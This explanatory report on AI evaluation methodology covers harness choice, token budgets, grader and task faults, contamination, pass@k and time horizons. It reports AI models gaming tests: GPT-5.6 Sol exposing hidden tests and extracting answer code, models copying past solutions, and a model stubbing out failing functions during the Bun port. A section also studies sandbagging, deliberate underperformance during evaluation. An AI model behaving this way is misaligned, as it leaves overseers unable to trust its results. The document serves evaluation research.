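The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. The choice of harness makes a difference of 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. The effect of the harness therefore depends on effort, and effort matters a great deal in one harness and hardly at all in the other. Changing one setting at a time would miss this. When two settings might substitute for each other, as retained reasoning and fresh reasoning seem to, it is worth testing all four combinations of high and low.

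Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that figures out a game sooner takes fewer steps to finish it. In the Standard harness, medium effort cost nearly twice as much as maximum effort and scored lower.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under one provider-neutral interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its own developer's features. It prefers the Standard harness for comparisons and believes a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. OpenAI objects that developers neither train nor deploy their models that way. Both positions seem reasonable, but the same interface doesn't handicap every model equally, since a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do. Unlike the hand-built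 harness, the adapter consists of general features for managing context.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

Astra also played in a third harness that let it write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and simulators for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so results from that harness measure the model and its software together.

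### How success grows with the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how success depends on the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens per attempt added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking exercises. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10, but a full test needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens on two simulated networks, with no plateau.

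A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for jobs that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon of the best models on short cyber tasks from roughly 2 to 14 hours. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its regular series, because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It accepts that the figures in this series understate what the models can do.

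Outside hacking the picture is mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks, with compaction and the chance to submit many answers:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
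| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small mostly because testers already use large budgets there. On HealthBench, by contrast, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

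Feedback during the test also affects the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. A bookkeeper has no such answer key, so the second figure is closer to real use. Even that figure is generous, because it counts a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, much as pass@k counts a success in any of *k* attempts.

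Giving a model more tokens sometimes has no effect or makes its results worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. METR quadrupled Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed. On a network-defence benchmark in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the agent often used the extra budget to run more log searches after it had missed the field that mattered. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that model rankings can reverse as the budget changes, so a comparison at one limit may pick the wrong model for another.

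A tester doesn't need a new set of runs for every limit. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends imposing lower limits afterwards on runs that have already finished, so that the model, the tasks and even the luck stay the same. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves in this way:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is the score of run $i$, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run used to first reach that score, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $\kappa_i$ is within the budget $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of five runs of the ledger job succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens. The success rate is then 40% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% with 5 million and 80% with 10 million.

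The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the lower limit. That is doubtful if the harness tells the model how much budget remains, because a model that is running low on budget may hurry to submit something.

### Two Erdős problems or five

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on Epoch AI's set of 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. A solution had to be a formal proof or disproof that software could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, but these results don't show what the models could do with a larger budget.

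Epoch also made further attempts with Astra alone, and across all of its attempts the model solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two problems in the official score are the ones Astra solved every time, always for less than $300. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the budget alone would have excluded them. Chance also played a part, since most attempts at problems 548 and 571 failed. The extra attempts varied in budget, number and agent setup all at once, so they can't show how much each contributed.

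Astra's official score of 2 of 68 is a fair basis for comparing it with the other four models. Its score of 5 of 68 across all attempts is better evidence of what it can do with a large budget, but comparing that score with the zeros of models that had one $300 attempt each would be unfair. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the official run cost roughly $20,000 and all of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra problems cost about $65,000 each.

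The official run also undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 reached $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405, but they couldn't correct the model's pacing. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently with an accurate figure.

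By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The page lists Epoch's official runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately, so they aren't combined into one score. The outside solutions show that a problem Astra had repeatedly failed to solve might be only weeks from a solution, although they don't show that Astra could have solved it.

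### Missing conditions in published research

Epoch was unusual in publishing its budget, its harness and its mistake. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a model and met the inclusion criteria. For 12,668 of these, they compared the tested models with the best public model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

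The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers said when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the gap or researchers careful enough to state their dates also use newer models.

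Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. That kind of omission could hide a difference of more than 25 points on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. Yet 52.5% of the abstracts, after correction for classification errors, drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor use an imaginary but typical study to show how this can mislead. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, on medical cases and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor or a regulator may then rely on the claim. Each missing condition may lower the score a little, and the losses can add up. If nine settings each preserved 95% of performance and their effects multiplied, only 63% would remain. Real settings interact, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so this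 figure is only an illustration.

The audit didn't repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model. Positive findings are more reliable than negative ones. If an old, badly prompted model could do a task, a new one can probably be made to do it too, but a claim that AI can't do a task may have been wrong even when it was published.

Old measurements of the elicitation gap can mislead in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR in which elicitation made far more difference on some agent tasks than the choice of model version, but METR's 2026 comparison found no clear benefit from specialized harnesses. A tester needs to measure the gap again for each new model.

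### Models that hide an ability

Poor conditions can hold back a model that is doing its best, but a model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) define sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation, distinct from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. They cite earlier experiments in which models did this without being explicitly told to.

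To test elicitation methods, researchers need a model that they know has a particular ability. They either instruct a model to answer wrongly or train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then remove the password and measure how much of the known performance a method recovers. If the model scores 80% with the password and 30% without it, a method that reaches 60% has recovered 30 of the 50 hidden percentage points.

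Common ways to give a model a fair chance include adding worked examples to the prompt and training the model further. Niyigaba and colleagues instead disabled some of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from one part of a text into another. They gave four open models multiple-choice questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded which heads varied together. With the incentive to answer wrongly, heads had fewer connections within their usual groups. Disabling the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than disabling random heads, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were instructed to answer correctly.

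How much the method recovered varied by model. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to customers. It also needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison, and testers who suspect a model of sandbagging don't know which of its behaviour is honest. A model that had learned to hide an ability for its own ends might also hide it differently from one following a researcher's prompt. Success on these test models is encouraging, but a suspect model may still be sandbagging even if the method recovers nothing from it.

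### What to record and when to stop

AISI recommends publishing every limit on tokens, turns, cost and time, and ARC Prize specifies the model, reasoning level and token limits for each test. Someone who wants to repeat or interpret a result needs at least the following:

- the exact model version and the dates of the runs
- the full prompt, including any examples and system prompt
- the harness and its version, the tools, and what it keeps, deletes or compacts
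- the reasoning effort and any other model settings
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether the model could see them
- the number of attempts and submissions, and any feedback between them
- any fine-tuning, with the data
- how many runs ended at a limit, and the total cost
- the other setups that the tester tried, including those that didn't help

The last item matters because the best of ten setups will look good partly by luck.

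For the budget, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percent, and they call the remaining growth weak if $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. If the accounting firm runs 60 tasks five times each, one late success among the 300 runs adds 0.33 points and exceeds that limit. A threshold of 5 points per tenfold increase, which allows about four late successes, would be more practical for a set of that size.

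AISI also discusses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It's useful for finding the most economical budget but a poor measure of the most a model can do. If doubling the budget raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, the cost per success goes up even though the model solves 50% more tasks.

A workable stopping rule for the firm would be:

1. Set a total budget and a list of settings to try before the first run, and reserve some tasks for the final score.
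2. Read the failed runs, and fix every failure that comes from an unclear instruction, the harness or a limit.
3. Double the token limit until $g$ falls below the chosen threshold.
4. Try at least two changes of different kinds, such as another harness and a few worked examples.
5. Stop when neither raises the score by more than it varies between repeated runs of the same setup. If the money runs out first, report that instead.

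Even then, failing to elicit an ability never proves that the model lacks it. If 30 independent runs of a task all fail, the success rate under those conditions is probably below 10%, but that bound doesn't apply to a harness or prompt that nobody tried. The firm should report "no success in 30 runs with this setup, at up to 20 million tokens each" rather than "the model can't do this".

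## Scoring hard tasks and reading the results

Suppose the accounting firm runs one of its hard tasks 20 times with the same model and setup. The task is to reconcile a ledger in which some customers paid several invoices with one transfer, and the automatic check passes 12 of the 20 finished files. The firm could report a success rate of 60% and move on. But a badly written task, a faulty check, a shortcut or a remembered answer could also have produced those 12 passes, so it should ask five questions in this order:

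1. Is the task sound?
2. Is the grader right?
3. Did the model solve the task by permitted means?
4. Could it have seen the answer?
5. How uncertain is the rate?

A fault in the task can spoil all 20 runs, so it makes sense to look for one first. A faulty grader does less damage, because the firm can correct it and rerun it on the saved files. Shortcuts and remembered answers matter mainly in runs that passed, which the firm can't identify until the grader is right. Uncertainty comes last because a confidence interval accounts only for chance and can't correct a rate that is wrong for some other reason.

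### Faulty tasks

A task whose check rejects every correct answer looks like one that is too hard, because every model fails it. A faulty task can also make a capable model look only partly capable. Suppose the instructions don't specify whether to record a split payment as one row or several, and the check accepts only several. A model that always reconciles the ledger correctly, but uses several rows in only 60% of its runs, will pass about 12 times in 20. A model that always uses several rows, but gets the matching wrong in 40% of its runs, will score about the same. To tell the two models apart, the firm has to open the eight or so failed files and see whether the amounts are right.

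SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code before the repair, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

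In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for fixes that weren't in the description. One description mentions a single bug, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

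The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining gap may therefore have come from the test, and the slow rise in scores from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months may not have meant that models were reaching their limit. The errors remained even though experts had already cleaned up the benchmark once, with three of them reviewing each candidate problem.

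OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the set), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter let through. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower fault than "broken", so the two audits don't necessarily disagree.

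The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. This is possible because some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes, while others can be passed by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. An audit can therefore lower or raise a score.

Mathematical benchmarks depend on their official answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the full review in June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Digital Applied quotes Epoch's comparison with the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet. The comparison may be fair,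 but it's also a reason to distrust benchmarks that nobody has audited so closely. Few people can solve the hardest problems, so a wrong official answer can go unnoticed until a model is good enough to reveal the error.

Some tasks fail before the model has done anything. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 desktop tasks, one of which had no valid score after a setup failure and counts as zero for both systems. Scoring it this way keeps the comparison reasonably fair but can lower each success rate by up to 1.2 points. The firm should rerun any task that fails this way, or leave it out and report the smaller number of tasks.

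### Wrong graders

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models examined every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. According to the final labels, 15.3% of the runs were wrongly scored as failures (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the checker had rejected a correct result, and in 7 the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

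The error rate seems to depend on the type of checker. Dong and colleagues found no failures that were scored wrongly among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in business software, and 5 among 23 from WebArena, which often compares an answer with fixed text. The samples are small, though, and 0 out of 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Dong and colleagues' own labels are uncertain too. Of the 104 failed runs that everyone reviewed, one language model judged that 7.7% had been wrongly marked as failures, while one group of people put the figure at 20.2%. When Dong and colleagues hid the screenshots from two models, the number of correct results found among the failures fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. A tester who saves only the text of a session may be unable to tell afterwards whether the grader was right.

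At a rate of 15.3%, about one of the firm's eight failures would have been graded wrongly. The firm must also review the 12 passes, because correcting grading errors only among the failures can raise the score but never lower it. Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, so their audit gives no estimate of how often checkers accept bad work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives an example of how a checker can accept a wrong answer. One task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route will pass if the checker tests only the points along the way. To find such errors, the lab generates tests for each checker, has two people do the whole task, and then reads what several strong agents did with it.

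OSWorld 2.0 uses a language model as the judge where no simple check is possible, which accounts for 11.53% of the total score. The lab first tests each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in its own runs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one Qwen model, in the same configuration, to do the tasks, judge them and answer questions as the user. A model may well miss the same mistake when grading that it missed when doing the task, so a different model is a safer judge. The effect on the score is probably small here because the judge decides so little of it.

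### Forbidden shortcuts

Even a correct file is poor evidence of skill if the model copied it from a folder it wasn't supposed to open. METR (2026) found this problem on a larger scale in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

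The 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The figures are so far apart because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted across tasks of different lengths, and a few results on the longest tasks can shift it a lot. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It thinks its tasks can't give reliable figures anywhere near 270 hours, and excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks.

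The usual rule also has problems. It treats Sol as unable to do any task on which it cheated, though Sol might have done some of them honestly. But if METR missed some of the cheating, the 11.3-hour estimate is too high. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, and a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR believes that Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models, which fits the lower figure better. It bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

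Suppose that in 3 of the firm's 12 passes, the model opened a folder containing the finished reconciliation. The success rate would be 45% (9 of 20) if the firm counts those runs as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes, and 53% (9 of 17) if it excludes them. The firm can avoid choosing among these rates by removing the folder, forbidding the use of earlier reconciliations in the instructions, and repeating all 20 runs. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the explicit rule alone may make a difference.

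### Remembered answers

Contamination occurs when a model has already seen a test's questions or answers, usually in its training data. A related problem is that an agent may find them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

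On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. It passed the faulty task because its training data included the project's history. Such contamination can hide faults in a test, since a task that some model passes looks solvable.

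To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for 15 turns, using varied prompts. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. A model that recites a solution has almost certainly seen it, but models may also have learned something useful from solutions they can't recite.

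Comparing dates is a simpler check. Every solution to the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's newest set came after June 2026. That is the latest published knowledge cutoff (the date at which training data ends) of any model Epoch has tested on the set. If the published cutoffs are right, the models can't have learned those solutions in training.

Another check is to hold back some questions, as Humanity's Last Exam does. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI originally commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and can see the answers to all but 50.

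The firm has never published its ledger, so the model probably didn't learn the answer in training. If the firm still suspects that it did, it can change the names and amounts and run the task another 20 times. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new version, but with 20 runs of each, a drop of less than about 30 points could be luck.

### How uncertain 12 out of 20 is

Assume now that all 12 passes and all 8 failures are genuine. The observed rate is 60%, but another 20 runs might well produce 9 successes or 15. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, its limits are

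$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 20$, the limits are 38.7% and 78.1%. The model might succeed less than half the time or more than three quarters of the time. With 48 successes in 80 runs, the interval would be about 49% to 70%, so four times as many runs make it roughly half as wide.

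A simpler formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a similar interval here but is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 20 runs had succeeded, its interval would have zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%.

The interval applies only to this task. To estimate how well the model does on hard reconciliations in general, the firm needs to test it on more of them, because repeating one task can't show how much results vary between tasks.

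### One success in three, or three in a row

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* do. The firm can estimate both for $k = 3$ from its existing 20 runs by calculating the chance of each outcome when three of them are picked at random.

There are $\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$ ways to pick three runs from 20. The eight failures can form $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ groups in which all three failed, and every other group contains at least one success:

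$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - \frac{\binom{8}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = 1 - \frac{56}{1140} \approx 95\%$$

The 12 successes can form $\binom{12}{3} = 220$ groups in which all three succeeded:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}3 = \frac{\binom{12}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{220}{1140} \approx 19\%$$

Calculating $0.6^3$ gives 22%, but this method overstates pass^3 on average because the 60% is itself an estimate. Counting groups avoids this bias but becomes unreliable when *k* is close to the number of runs. With only eight failures, any group of nine must include a success, so the formula gives a pass@9 of exactly 100%, even though nine new runs could all fail.

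The uncertainty in the success rate carries over to both figures:

| Use | Measure | Estimate | Range if the true rate is 39–78% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | Success rate | 60% | 39–78% |
| Three attempts, with a dependable way to pick out a correct one | pass@3 | 95% | 77–99% |
| Three monthly reconciliations that nobody checks | pass^3 | 19% | 6–48% |

Pass@*k* is also a reasonable measure of whether a model can do a task at all. It doesn't measure how reliably the model does the task, so pass@3 is the wrong figure for a company to quote for a product meant to work unattended.

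Grader errors also affect these figures more than they affect a single success rate. If a model never solves a task but the checker wrongly accepts 5% of its attempts, its pass@20 will be about 64%. If a model always succeeds but the checker wrongly rejects 10% of its attempts, its pass^3 will be about 73%.

With several tasks, the firm should calculate pass@3 and pass^3 for each one and then average them. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has the same average success rate as one that always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the rest. For the second model, pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%, so extra attempts waste money.

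### Complete and partial credit

So far, each run has been scored as a pass or a fail. On long tasks, this gives a model that does nothing the same score as one that makes a single mistake at the end. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore reports two scores. Its tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The partial score is the average credit earned at the checkpoints, and the complete score counts only tasks with full credit.

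In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 54.8% partial credit but only 20.6% of tasks completed. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit and completed 13.0%. Finished tasks account for 20.6 of Opus 4.8's 54.8 points, so it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. GPT-5.5 earned about 42% on its unfinished tasks. Opus 4.8 was therefore ahead mainly because it finished more tasks, and partial scores alone understate the gap for someone who needs finished work. No model the lab compared completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

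Small error rates are enough to keep completion low. If a task has 27 checkpoints and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will earn 95% partial credit on average but complete the task only a quarter of the time.

Whether to give partial credit or score a task as pass or fail depends on whether unfinished work is useful. An expense claim that the model fills in but never submits is useless to the person waiting for the money. A ledger with 390 of 400 rows correctly matched could save a bookkeeper hours, as long as the model marks the ten rows it couldn't match. If it doesn't, someone has to check all 400. Partial scores also depend on which steps the test's designers reward and how much weight they give each one, so 55% on one benchmark can't be compared with 55% on another.

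### What the port of Bun establishes

Some jobs are too large to run 20 times. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was originally written in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, another programming language. At peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. After 11 days in May 2026, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

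Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation, having found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code in July. Anthropic was therefore shipping the port to users, though Bun had so far released it only in its test channel.

The Rust version of Bun is strong evidence that a model can do a job of this size with the right harness, budget and supervisor, but very weak evidence of how often such a job would succeed. One success in one attempt gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the success rate, and even that range assumes Sumner would have published a failure. Bun was also an unusually good candidate, because its tests were written in a third language and could check the Rust version without changes.

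The port doesn't show what the model would have done alone, either. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any code was written, and for most of the 11 days he watched the work and changed the process when it went wrong. Early on, copies of the model undid one another's work by running commands that affected the shared files. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, the model replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so he gave the copies that reviewed the code a stricter rule. Without a log of every correction, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to him.

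The test suite runs nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one of the Linux systems, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. It still missed at least 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, a check in the Zig code also updated a list. The equivalent check in Rust is left out of the version that users receive, so the update was lost too. In another, a placeholder of 64 remained where the original used a much larger number, so large projects crashed.

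The model kept revising the code until the tests passed, so the passes are weaker evidence about anything the tests don't cover. The 19 faults are only the ones somebody found. But by Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, so Bun may well be more reliable than before.

Estimating a success rate would require similar ports of other programs, with a record of every human correction. Ten ports at the same price would cost about $1.65 million, and even if all ten succeeded, the lower limit of the confidence interval for the success rate would be 72%.

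## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

The accounting firm's 12 passes in 20 apply to one task of one length. If the ledger covered a year instead of a month, the success rate would probably be lower. The firm could estimate how much lower by testing the model on many tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve, or by testing it on longer versions of a single task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

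METR fits a curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the procedure:

1. *Collect tasks of very different lengths.* The original suite had 170 computing tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours.
2. *Time skilled people on them.* Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, METR's researchers estimated the length.
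3. *Run the model about eight times on each task*, and mark every run as a pass or a fail. (Runs in which METR detects cheating normally count as fails.)
4. *Fit a logistic curve* of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. *Read off the lengths* at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
6. *Estimate the uncertainty* by redrawing the tasks and runs at random thousands of times and repeating the fit.

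The curve in step 4 is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls. This is the Rasch model with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty, plus a slope. The difference is that the difficulty comes from timing people and not from the models' own results.

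With natural logarithms, setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

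The 289 minutes are not the model's running time, and they don't mean it can do every task of that length. The human times are also lower than an employer might expect, because METR counts only successful attempts. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

### Recent values and the limits of the suite

METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. All the values below come from it except the one for Opus 4.6, which Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR's website in April:

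| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, and METR again warned that measurements at that level are noisy. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has actual human timings for only five of those.

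The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed its suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

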